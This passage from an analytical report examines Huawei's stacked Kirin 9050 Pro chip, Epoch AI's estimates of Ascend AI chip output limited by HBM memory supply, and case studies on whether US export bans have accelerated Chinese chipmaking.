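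This raises density without shrinking the transistors, because the industry counts transistors per square millimetre of chip area and two layers share the same area. It also shortens the distance signals travel, since a wire that ran across the die can now go straight up. Long wires take more time and energy to drive, so shorter ones allow a faster clock, a lower voltage or some of each.

Huawei's first folded chip went on sale in September 2026 in the Mate XT 2, a tri-fold phone. The company called the chip Kirin 2026 during development and sells it as the Kirin 9050 Pro. According to He Tingbo, it has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million in the Kirin 9030 Pro.

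That 155 million is the chip in which Ahmad and Wagner counted 113 million. Huawei uses a simpler formula:

density = 2 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height)

With the measured 57 nm and 228 nm, this gives 154 million transistors per square millimetre. The calculation assumes two transistors at every gate position, whereas Ahmad and Wagner average two common types of cell that leave some positions unused. Scaling the result to match their method gives about 174 million for the folded chip, still short of the 224 million in a single layer of TSMC's N3P.

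Huawei also reports large power savings at equal performance. Power fell by 41% in the main processor core and by 66% in the NPU, the part of the chip that runs AI models, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026). Much of the saving comes from lower voltage, because the energy used per switch is proportional to the square of the voltage. In the NPU, the voltage fell from 0.85 to 0.55 volts, which alone would cut energy by 58%. Shorter wires and other changes account for the rest.

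Huawei could lower the voltage that far because the new NPU does the same work at a 63% slower clock. It must therefore do about 2.7 times as much per clock tick, which probably means many more arithmetic units working slowly. *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026) emphasizes wires, arguing that moving data uses most of a chip's energy. The two explanations are compatible, since stacking makes room for the extra units and shortens the wires between them. But the result is for a chip that uses its extra transistors to save power. He Tingbo warned that power could go up if designers use all the time they save to run a faster clock.

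Photographs of the chip suggest that the first version is less ambitious than the name LogicFolding implies. The analysis firm Kurnal Insights found two dies of 120.65 mm² each, one mainly for logic and the other for cache memory, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝*. An analyst who studied the photographs thought SMIC made the logic die on N+3 and the memory die on the older N+2. AMD already sells processors with cache stacked on logic. He Tingbo calls the design deliberately conservative and says Huawei folded only selected critical paths. G. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights sees little new in the idea in *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law* (2026).

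The bonding is still impressive. At a spacing of 1.5 micrometres, each die has room for about 54 million connections, which is consistent with Huawei's count of more than 50 million. Only about 5 million carry useful signals, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為首款邏輯折疊晶片量產 麒麟9050系列晶體管密度增53%*. Most of the others distribute power. Huawei plans to reduce the spacing to 1 micrometre in 2027 and has begun testing that year's chip.

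### Why AI chips have to wait

Huawei plans to first use LogicFolding in its Ascend line with the Ascend 990, around 2030, after its suppliers have practised on several more generations of phone chips.

Heat is a much bigger problem in an AI chip than in a phone chip. Suppose a 400 mm² die gives off 300 watts, or 75 watts per square centimetre. Two such dies, stacked, would send 150 watts through each square centimetre of the surface touching the cooler, and heat from the far die would have to pass through the near one first. If the stack used 41% less power for the same work, as Huawei reports for its phone core, the heat would fall to about 89 watts per square centimetre, 18% more than the single die for twice the computing. Heat therefore doesn't rule out folding, as long as Huawei can repeat the phone savings in a chip that customers want to run at full speed.

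Under the simple yield formula, splitting a fixed amount of logic across two stacked layers does not change the yield. A single 400 mm² die has a yield of 35%. Two 200 mm² layers each have a yield of 59%, so the chance that both work is also 35%. But Huawei wants more transistors per chip, which means stacking two full 400 mm² dies, and the chance that both work is only 12%. Epoch AI makes the same calculation for 800 mm² dies and gets about 1%, compared with roughly half for a stack of two phone dies.

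Those figures assume that the factory bonds whole wafers together, as Huawei does, so it cannot discard bad dies first and may attach a good die to a bad one. Two wafers of 400 mm² dies would supply about 100 working dies for ordinary chips but only about 17 working stacks. If the factory tested the dies first and bonded only the good ones, it could make up to 50 stacks.

It is unclear whether Huawei can buy the tools it needs for stacking chips. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* quotes a Taiwanese professor, B.W. Yang, who says strict export controls on the machines that bond individual dies pushed Huawei towards bonding whole wafers. But Epoch AI lists both die-bonding and wafer-bonding machines as uncontrolled. It says the controls mainly cover the tools that make vertical connections through the silicon, which matter most when Huawei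 goes beyond two layers.

He Tingbo says that the folded Kirin's yield is already slightly better than its predecessor's, according to Caixin Global (2026). That is a strong claim, because the new chip uses about 241 mm² of silicon, up from about 140 mm². If the old chip had a 70% yield, the average defect density would have had to fall from about 0.26 to 0.15 per square centimetre for the new chip to match it. Some of the improvement could come from the memory die, since designers can build in spare memory cells to replace faulty ones. But Huawei puts the chip only in its most expensive phones, which IT之家 takes as a hint that the yield of finished packages may still be low.

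A folded AI chip needs more memory bandwidth as well as better yields. Data enters today's AI chips through the edges of the logic die. Doubling a die's width and height makes room for four times as many arithmetic units but only doubles the length of its edges. Adding a second layer of logic doubles the number of arithmetic units without adding any edge. He Tingbo proposes bonding memory to the face of the die and bringing power in from the back, so that memory bandwidth and power delivery both grow with the die's area. Huawei has not yet shipped an AI chip built this way, and the software for designing one is immature. Researchers at Peking University only recently announced a prototype tool for laying out folded circuits.

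Huawei's competitors can also stack layers, and they start with denser ones. Huawei plans to reach 400 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031 by its own formula, or about 295 million by Ahmad and Wagner's measure. Counting both layers as Huawei does, Ahmad and Wagner calculate that AMD's MI450X, which stacks a 2 nm die on a 3 nm one, reaches a theoretical 460 million in 2026.

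## How much AI computing China can produce at home

Huawei's AI chips will have a single layer of logic until about 2030. Until then, China's output of computing power depends mostly on how many of these single-layer Ascend chips Huawei can finish, which in 2026 depends on memory. Epoch AI's September 2026 model of Huawei's production therefore estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each source and how many chips that memory would supply.

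### Where 1.5 million chips come from

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Analysts compare chips of different strengths in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI divides the number of operations a chip can do each second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format, by the H100's 1,979 trillion. The Ascend 950 does about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as 0.51 H100e. The older Ascend 910C has no 8-bit mode, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead.

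| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese memory other than HBM | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM, from CXMT and a smaller firm, XMC | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
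| Total | | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 |

Epoch AI published the units and the total, and the other figures are derived from them. The 910C rates higher than its successor because its logic dies are larger. Chips with foreign memory account for 43% of the total. Much of that memory comes from a stockpile of about 13 million HBM stacks that Chinese firms built before the December 2024 controls. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

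Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, averaging 3.9 H100e each. That comes to 23 million H100e, or 26 times Huawei's total. Even at the high end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the low end of its range for Nvidia, Huawei's output is only 6% of Nvidia's.

Sales figures support the estimate of 1.5 million. The market research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips shipped in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Baptista and Pan in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* puts Huawei's shipments for all of 2025 at about 812,000. If shipments rise from the first half to the second by the same proportion as in 2025, Huawei will ship about 1.5 million chips in 2026.

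### Why memory runs out first

A language model first reads a question all at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch the weights they need from memory again. DeepSeek's V4 model has up to 1 trillion weights but uses only about 37 billion at a time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. At one byte per weight, that is 37 gigabytes for each token. Memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes a second could support at most 43 tokens a second for one user, while 4 terabytes a second could support 108. One fetch can serve many users at once, but memory bandwidth still limits writing speed more than arithmetic does.

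Huawei split the Ascend 950 into two products for this reason. The 950PR, for the reading stage, has 128 gigabytes of memory that runs at 1.6 terabytes a second. Huawei calls this memory HBM of its own design. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper memory used in phones, partly because in a photograph said to show the chip, the memory is too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Huawei intends the 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, for writing answers and training models. It has the same logic dies, with HBM that runs at 4 terabytes a second.

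Logic dies are easier for Huawei to get than memory. Epoch AI's figure of 1.07 million Ascend 950s would require 2.14 million logic dies. That takes about 4,500 wafers a month if each wafer yields 50 working dies and 80% of packages succeed, or about 13,000 at a 12% die yield. But SMIC's advanced lines also make Huawei's phone processors, and 30 million of those a year would take another 7,800 wafers a month. Other Chinese AI chip designers need wafers too. If SMIC can process 45,000 advanced wafers a month, as SemiAnalysis estimated, memory is clearly the tighter limit. If the true figure is under 20,000, as Nikkei reported, logic is nearly as scarce. UBS names both HBM and advanced manufacturing capacity as limits on Chinese output in 2026 and 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *瑞銀：陸AI晶片規模將暴衝 本土廠商明年市占率超過八成*.

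Beijing's negotiators seem to consider memory the more urgent problem. In 2025 trade talks they asked Washington to relax its export controls on HBM, and SemiAnalysis noticed that they did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

CXMT has started making HBM3, a generation that South Korean firms began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to the Hindustan Times. *80% брака. Китайцы сами освоили выпуск передовой памяти HBM3* (2026), citing the Korean newspaper Chosun, reports that about 25% to 30% of CXMT's eight-layer stacks work at first and about 70% of those pass the final tests, which leaves 18% to 21%. CXMT can make the individual DRAM dies well enough but has trouble with the roughly 3,000 vertical connections in each stack.

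One bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If every layer has the same chance of joining correctly, a 27% yield for eight-layer stacks implies a success rate of about 85% per layer, since 0.85⁸ is about 0.27. The 70% yield that Reuters' sources attribute to SK Hynix would imply about 96% per layer for a stack of the same height. The larger version of Huawei's 950DT needs four twelve-layer stacks, and at 85% per layer only 14% of such stacks would work. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will ship a smaller version in 2026, with four eight-layer stacks.

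CXMT is nevertheless moving on to HBM3E, the next generation. *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, an October 2026 Reuters report in The Standard, puts yields at 20% to 30% and cites one source who said the chips performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. CXMT is going ahead because Chinese chip designers can't get enough memory elsewhere. Huawei and three rivals had already raised their chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose.

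Money is less of a constraint for CXMT. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.8 billion, about seven times that of a year earlier, according to Global Times. Less than 9% of its wafers go into HBM, so it has plenty of DRAM capacity to convert. It first needs more drilling and stacking equipment, much of which it can still buy from Japan, and more practice using it.

### What Epoch AI expects by 2028 and 2030

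With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make only about 120,000 H100e in 2026, while Nvidia makes nearly 200 times as much. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in how many wafers go into each company's HBM, what share of those wafers becomes usable memory, and how much computing power each chip has per gigabyte of HBM. The first two differences together give Nvidia 73 times as much usable HBM. Its chips also have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, which brings the total gap to about 197 times.

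| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. On that basis, Huawei could make just under 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's memory shortage would ease, but Nvidia would be shipping a much stronger chip, Rubin Ultra.

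Epoch AI considered an optimistic case for 2030 in which all Chinese memory makers together process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 million to 18 million H100e, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia makes in 2028. Nvidia will presumably make more in 2030, so the percentage for that year would be lower.

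The 1% estimate for 2028 is probably too low, because it leaves out smuggled memory and all chips without HBM. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips have no HBM, though Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's roadmap that it will keep making them. But the Ascend 960PR, due in the third quarter of 2027, has only a quarter of the memory bandwidth of the 960DT, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. That looks like the same approach Huawei took with the 950PR. Each million 960PRs would add about a million H100e, so Huawei might reach 2% or 3% of Nvidia's output instead of 1%.

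Nvidia's side of the 2028 comparison is uncertain too, because reports of Rubin Ultra's memory range from 192 gigabytes to 1 terabyte. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. If each chip instead had 512 gigabytes and Nvidia's supply of HBM stayed the same, Nvidia could make half as many chips, and its advantage would fall from about 100 times to about 50 times.

Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) highly speculative. The estimate assumes that smuggling explains unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors and that the memory cost $15 per gigabyte. Without smuggled memory, Huawei's 2026 output would be about 18% lower, or roughly 3% of Nvidia's, so the main result depends little on this estimate.

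A bigger weakness of the 2030 case is its assumption that Huawei could get enough logic dies. The case involves 3 million to 4.5 million Ascend 980s, each with eight times the 4-bit speed of a 950. Even on SMIC's N+5 process, which might be 45% denser than N+3, reaching that speed without better chip design would take about eleven 400 mm² dies per chip. At 50 working dies per wafer, Huawei would need roughly 55,000 to 80,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis expects SMIC's entire advanced capacity to be about that much in 2027. Better chip design would reduce the number of wafers needed, but China would probably still have to expand its logic fabs as well as its memory fabs.

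### How other forecasts compare

The other estimates differ from Epoch AI's in what they count, but they agree that Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's.

| Source | Date | Chinese output in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | 1.5 million Ascends, or 880,000 H100e | under 4% of Nvidia's output |
| Council on Foreign Relations | December 2025 | 2 million Huawei chips, assumed | 4% of Nvidia's output |
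| Institute for Progress | October 2025 | Huawei chips equal to 62,000–160,000 Nvidia B300s | 1–2% of American output |
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 Ascends from Chinese HBM | |

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, which it called a very aggressive assumption and double the highest public estimates. Huawei then shipped about that many, but its share of computing power still stayed close to the think tank's forecast because Nvidia's output grew too. The same analysis projects that Huawei will double its production to 4 million chips in 2027, but that its output will still fall to 2% of Nvidia's.

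The Institute for Progress figures that Feith gave to the Senate are in Nvidia B300s. A B300 can do 6.75 times as many 4-bit operations a second as an Ascend 950, so Epoch AI's 1.07 million Ascend 950s equal about 158,000 B300s. That is near the top of the institute's range before counting any 910Cs. The result depends heavily on the number format. In an analysis of exports of older Nvidia chips, the Institute for Progress estimated that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much newly made computing power as China in 2026, depending on whether it used 4-bit or 8-bit speeds for Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

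SemiAnalysis correctly estimated that Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's 240,000. It wrongly concluded from this that, without smuggling, China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. Huawei then planned to make 750,000 of its 950PR chips, probably with phone-type memory, which SemiAnalysis had dismissed as unsuitable for leading language models.

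### A large share of a small supply

Chinese firms have taken most of their home market for AI chips, even though Nvidia leads in computing power. Their share rose from 41% of the roughly 4 million chips sold in China in 2025 to about 64% in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures in 世界新聞網's *瑞銀：中國AI晶片境內市占率 2028年料達88%*. UBS expects it to reach 83% in 2027 and 88% in 2028.

Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market can rise simply because foreign chips stop arriving. If no foreign chips reached China, they would have 100% of the market even if they made only a handful. UBS expects them to ship 5.5 million chips in 2028, which it thinks will still be 20% to 30% fewer than buyers want.

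In the first half of 2026, China accounted for about 6% of the world's supply of AI chips and 20% to 30% of demand, according to Global Times. If Chinese firms sold all their chips at home, they would meet only about 20% to 30% of Chinese demand. China also has less computing power than its share of demand would suggest. About 10% of the AI computing power that chipmakers have shipped since 2022 has ended up in China, including the chips it makes itself, and 72% in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

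Published market shares are hard to compare:

| Source | Period | Nvidia | Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | 2025 | 40% | |
| Vendor figures in Tom's Hardware | 2025 | 55% | 41% |
| Jensen Huang | May 2026 | zero | |
| IDC | first half of 2026 | 34% | about 64% |
| Bernstein, forecast | 2026 | 8% | |
| TrendForce, forecast | 2026 | | nearly 90% |

Huang was talking about Nvidia's official business, which shipped no new AI chips to Chinese customers in the first half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips for the same period but didn't say which models they were or whether they included smuggled ones.

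By November, the two forecasts for 2026 also conflicted with IDC's figures. IDC expects the Chinese market to grow 19% this year, to about 4.8 million chips. Bernstein's 8% share for Nvidia would be about 380,000 chips, far fewer than IDC had counted by June. TrendForce raised its forecast of the Chinese firms' share from about half to nearly 90% after Beijing pressed companies to buy domestic chips. It also expects China to ship 5 million high-end AI chips in 2026. If those are all Chinese designs, Chinese firms alone would sell more chips than IDC expects for the entire market.

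Chip counts also don't measure computing power. At Epoch AI's average of 0.59 H100 equivalents (H100e) per chip, Huawei's 572,000 chips would equal about 340,000 H100e. Nvidia sold only 19% more chips in China than Huawei did, but if each was only as powerful as an H100, Nvidia's chips had twice the total computing power of Huawei's. Nvidia's 34% share of chips sold in China, as reported by IDC, could therefore be well over half of the computing power sold there.

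### Linking thousands of chips

Huawei says it aims to meet long-term demand for computing by building very large systems with chips made on the process nodes "practically available" in mainland China. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD can in principle connect 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in one fast network, while Nvidia's comparable system connects 72. Large models need fast connections between chips because a model with a trillion weights doesn't fit in any single chip's memory.

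At 4-bit precision, the 8,192 Ascend chips in a SuperPoD have about as much computing power on paper as 1,200 of Nvidia's B300s, or 17 of its 72-chip racks. Nvidia's customers can link 17 racks, but each chip can send data between racks at only about 100 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 within a rack. A SuperPoD would therefore have an advantage if chips far apart in it could exchange data much faster than 100 gigabytes a second each.

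Huawei advertises about 1 terabyte a second per chip in each direction. That is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network, and the data may reach a distant chip more slowly. Huawei connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024, and eight pods through another layer of switches. Data that crosses the whole system passes through shared links that can become congested. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how bad the congestion gets.

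The design works especially well for mixture-of-experts models. Engineers can spread a model's specialised parts across many chips, so each chip holds less of the model and its weaker arithmetic matters less. The chips must then exchange messages constantly, but Huawei says 96% of these are only two bytes long. Training runs that move large blocks of data between distant chips would gain much less.

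The systems Huawei has shown are also smaller than those it advertises. In July 2026 it exhibited an Atlas 950 with 1,024 chips, a single pod that needs no connections between pods. In September it said that the Atlas 950 was in large-scale commercial use, but did not give the systems' sizes. The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* reports that Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers, also without giving their sizes. The Atlas 960E, built on the next generation of Ascends, links up to 4,096 chips. TechRadar's *Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD aims to surpass Nvidia AI hardware in China* reports that placing its optical parts closer to the processors saves more than 550 kilowatts across the system, or about 134 watts per chip.

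Linking chips also doesn't increase their number. All the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would fill 39 full-size SuperPoDs. Huawei says it can't make enough chips for the Chinese market, and it has put off plans to sell them abroad, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

### Software, and what DeepSeek managed

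Developers write AI programs for Nvidia chips with CUDA, a set of software tools that Nvidia and its users have refined for nearly twenty years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018. Such software determines how work is divided among chips and how often they sit idle waiting for data, so it can matter as much as the hardware. In one SemiAnalysis test, the same rack of Nvidia chips produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another.

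DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia. It then designed V4, released in April 2026, to run well on Ascend chips and CANN. Huawei's engineers reportedly worked with DeepSeek before the launch. DeepSeek did not give Nvidia or AMD the same early access. Huawei's linked systems were ready to run V4 on the day it launched, and Alibaba and Tencent were offering it on their clouds within hours.

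Running a model is easier than training one. A company can adapt one finished model to a chip and then serve it millions of times, and a fault usually spoils only a few answers. Training keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, so one slow or faulty part can hold up the rest. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to power training. Huawei says tests of its 950DT chip went well and expects many Chinese developers to start training on it in 2027.

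Huawei has made its chips easier to program. Unlike earlier Ascends, the 950 supports CUDA's style of parallel programming, and Huawei has made many parts of CANN open source. Tom's Hardware reports more than four million CANN developers, while Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, put the number active each month in its AI chip ecosystem at 5,270. The larger number probably includes everyone who ever registered, so the smaller one is a better guide to how many people are finding and fixing CANN's faults.

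Even if Huawei's CANN software fully matched Nvidia's CUDA, the total computing power Huawei produces would still be worth less than 4% of Nvidia's. The comparison in H100e uses peak speeds, so it already assumes that Huawei's customers use as large a share of their chips' peak speed as Nvidia's do. For Huawei's output to be worth 10% of Nvidia's, its customers would have to use each unit of computing power about 2.6 times as efficiently as Nvidia's customers do.

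A few large buyers can still get a useful amount of computing power. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That would be half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The 160,000 chips would have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s.

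## Whether export bans speed up Chinese chipmaking

The main argument that export bans speed up Chinese chipmaking is that they give Chinese chipmakers customers such as DeepSeek. But the bans have also taken away machines, memory and foundry services that Chinese firms were using to improve. Supercomputers and Huawei's phones are the best cases for weighing the two effects, because for each, Washington blocked something on a clear date and a Chinese product later replaced it.

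### The 2015 ban on Intel processors

In 2013 the world's fastest computer was Tianhe-2, which China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) built around Intel processors. NUDT already designed its own processors, and press reports had suggested that they would power the whole machine, but they ran only the front end, which passes users' jobs to the Intel chips. Tsay (2013), in *The Tianhe-2 Supercomputer*, concluded that Chinese processors were not yet powerful enough for a top-ranked machine. He also described state plans for a machine of 50 to 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second) by 2015 and an exascale machine, of 1,000 petaflops, by 2020.

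In April 2015 Washington barred Intel from supplying high-end processors to several Chinese supercomputing centres. In June 2016 Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese machine with no Intel processors, took first place in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. It reached 93 petaflops on Linpack, nearly three times the speed of Tianhe-2. Linpack, the test that decides the ranking, measures how fast a computer solves a huge set of equations using 64-bit numbers.

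The ban probably didn't affect the timetable for TaihuLight, which appeared with Chinese processors fourteen months later. That is very little time to design a processor, make 40,960 of them and assemble the machine. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, reported that TaihuLight was already due to get the new Chinese processors. Its developer, the National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology (NRCPC), had built an earlier machine around its own 16-core chip in 2011.

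The ban changed the plans for Tianhe-2. According to Feldman, an upgrade with newer Intel processors would probably have taken it to around 100 petaflops well before TaihuLight was ready. NUDT instead designed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, and the upgraded machine appeared on the June 2018 list at 61 petaflops. The ban therefore probably delayed the upgrade by at least two years, and gave NUDT a reason to develop its own chip instead of buying Intel's as planned.

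### The processor in TaihuLight

TaihuLight's processor, the SW26010, has 256 small cores that do the arithmetic and four larger ones that manage them. It can do about 3 trillion calculations a second, roughly as many as Intel's comparable chip of the time and 22 times as many as NRCPC's 2011 processor. Many people suspected that NRCPC had derived the design from Alpha, an American processor of the 1990s, but it told Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, that it had not, according to The Next Platform's *A Look Inside China's Chart-Topping New Supercomputer*.

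NRCPC economised on memory in TaihuLight. Each small core has 64 kilobytes of working storage and no ordinary cache, and the main memory is an older, slower type. This hardly slows Linpack, but it does slow programs that keep fetching scattered data. On HPCG, a test closer to that kind of work, TaihuLight ran at 0.3% of its peak speed, while Japan's Fugaku reached 2.8%.

TOP500's *Highlights* (2016) describes TaihuLight's processors as "exclusively designed and built in China". Feldman says the National High Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center in Shanghai manufactured them, although design centres don't usually run fabs. NRCPC has never disclosed the process node. Tom's Hardware's *Architecture of Chinese Exascale Supercomputer Proposed* assumes that TSMC made the chip on its 28 nm process. If so, only the design was Chinese, and TaihuLight is almost no evidence of what Chinese fabs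 could do.

### From hidden machines to LineShine

NRCPC proposed an exascale successor with twice as many core groups on each chip and more than 80,000 chips. Tom's Hardware pointed out that such a chip needed a better process, either SMIC's 14 nm, which was unproven for large processors, or TSMC's 7 nm, which Washington could cut off.

China seems to have built exascale machines anyway. Two of them, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, became known through papers competing for the Gordon Bell Prize, a scientific computing award, but never appeared on the TOP500. China stopped submitting its fastest machines around 2021, after Washington put some of its supercomputing organisations on the Entity List, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*. Dongarra says Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit.

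In June 2026 China returned to first place on the TOP500 list of supercomputers with LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that reached 2.198 exaflops, over 20% more than El Capitan, which the American government uses to maintain its nuclear weapons. LineShine was still first in November, when China had 18 machines on the list and the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) reports that a smaller Chinese machine with Hygon processors and MetaX accelerators also joined the November list.

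The LineShine supercomputer has no GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. It uses only general-purpose processors, called LX2, with built-in units for multiplying matrices. *Chinese supercomputer powered by homegrown chips tops US models in global ranking* (Liu, 2026) reports that, according to the supercomputing centre, both the processors and their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are domestic. But *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) notes that the centre has not stated who makes the LX2 or on what process. Jon Peddie Research's *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs* attributes the chip to Huawei. Tom's Hardware infers by elimination that SMIC made it on a 7 nm-class process, since TSMC is unavailable.

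LineShine's hardware development began in 2023, after the October 2022 controls, and its unusual design may well be a response to them. LineShine also took advantage of a gap in the controls. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation calls general-purpose processors "a loophole in the current regulations" in Clark, *China takes supercomputer crown from US for first time since 2017*.

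### One machine and millions of chips

LineShine contains 45,360 LX2 processors with two compute dies each, or about 91,000 dies. Huawei needs about 2.14 million logic dies, 24 times as many, for the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects it to make this year. Nobody has published the size of an LX2 die, but if it is 800 mm² and only eight dies on each wafer work, SMIC would need about 11,300 wafers for the whole machine. That is well under a month's output at 20,000 wafers a month. A state laboratory can therefore tolerate yields that would be too low for a company selling AI chips.

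Memory is also a smaller problem. TaihuLight used no HBM, and LineShine has 32 gigabytes of it per processor, or 1.45 petabytes in total. That equals the memory in 11,000 Ascend 950PRs, which is about 1.5% of the number Huawei should make in 2026.

LineShine isn't especially large by AI standards. Dongarra gives its peak as about 40 quintillion 8-bit operations a second, equal to roughly 20,000 H100s. The two largest AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks together have the equivalent of 2.1 million H100s, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). Companies such as Google and xAI mostly don't enter their AI systems in the TOP500 ranking. LineShine came fourth on a benchmark that uses the less precise arithmetic common in AI, with 7.92 exaflops against El Capitan's 16.7, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

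A supercomputing centre can also choose its users. LineShine's engineers wrote matrix routines for the LX2, and scientific teams tuned their programs for it, including one that simulates 86 billion neurons. Huawei, by contrast, has to sell to thousands of companies that already have software written for Nvidia's chips. For these reasons, China's supercomputers are good evidence of its skill in processor design but weak evidence about its supply of AI chips.

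### Huawei's return to phones

Huawei's phones are a better test, because Huawei needs millions of chips. TSMC made Huawei's 2020 phone processor, the Kirin 9000, on its 5 nm process. After the Commerce Department's May 2020 rule, TSMC could no longer supply Huawei. Huawei went without a new high-end phone processor until August 2023, when it released the Kirin 9000S, which SMIC made on a 7 nm-class process. Huawei says it has shipped more than 100 million devices with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Global Times (2026). At the 320 working dies per wafer estimated earlier for the Kirin 9020, 100 million chips would take about 310,000 wafers.

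The best evidence that a ban can help Chinese fabs is HiSilicon's switch to SMIC. Until 2020, HiSilicon, the country's strongest chip designer, sent its best designs to Taiwan to be made. After that it had to work with SMIC, whatever the cost. Around that time, Tom's Hardware reported that SMIC, which was itself on the Entity List and struggling to get chemicals and spare parts, was returning to older processes. About two years later, SMIC was making 7 nm chips in quantity.

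The ban seems to have advanced Chinese fabs but set back Chinese phone chips, and Huawei is worse off. SMIC's newest process still falls short of the TSMC process Huawei was using in 2020, and the folded Kirin 9050 Pro makes up the difference in density only if two layers of transistors are counted. If Huawei had kept its access to TSMC, it could probably be using 3 nm processes today.

It is hard to say whether SMIC would have reached 7 nm without Huawei. It was developing its first 7 nm-class process before Huawei's Kirin chips returned, and in 2019 it was reportedly the customer for an ASML EUV machine. With EUV but without Huawei as a customer, SMIC might have had better equipment but less demanding customers.

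### Blocking products and blocking inputs

Huawei's case suggests that the effect of a US ban depends on what it blocks. A ban on selling a foreign product to Chinese buyers works roughly like a Chinese import tariff, and domestic producers gain the sales. If the ban covers machines or materials, those producers lose inputs they need. Some bans do both. TSMC's services were an input for Huawei and competed with SMIC's, and foreign HBM is an input for Huawei and competes with CXMT's.

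| What Washington or its allies blocked | Year | Chinese replacement | How it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel processors for Tianhe-2 | 2015 | Matrix-2000, on the 2018 list | 61 petaflops, against about 100 expected with Intel |
| EUV machines | 2019 | prototype in 2025 | no working chips by December 2025 |
| TSMC's 5 nm process for Huawei | 2020 | SMIC's 7 nm-class process, 2023 | SMIC's best process was still less dense in 2025 |
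| HBM | 2024 | CXMT's HBM3, 2026 | about a fifth of output usable |

In three of the four cases, a worse replacement arrived within about three years. Replacing EUV, the only machine among the four, has taken much longer.

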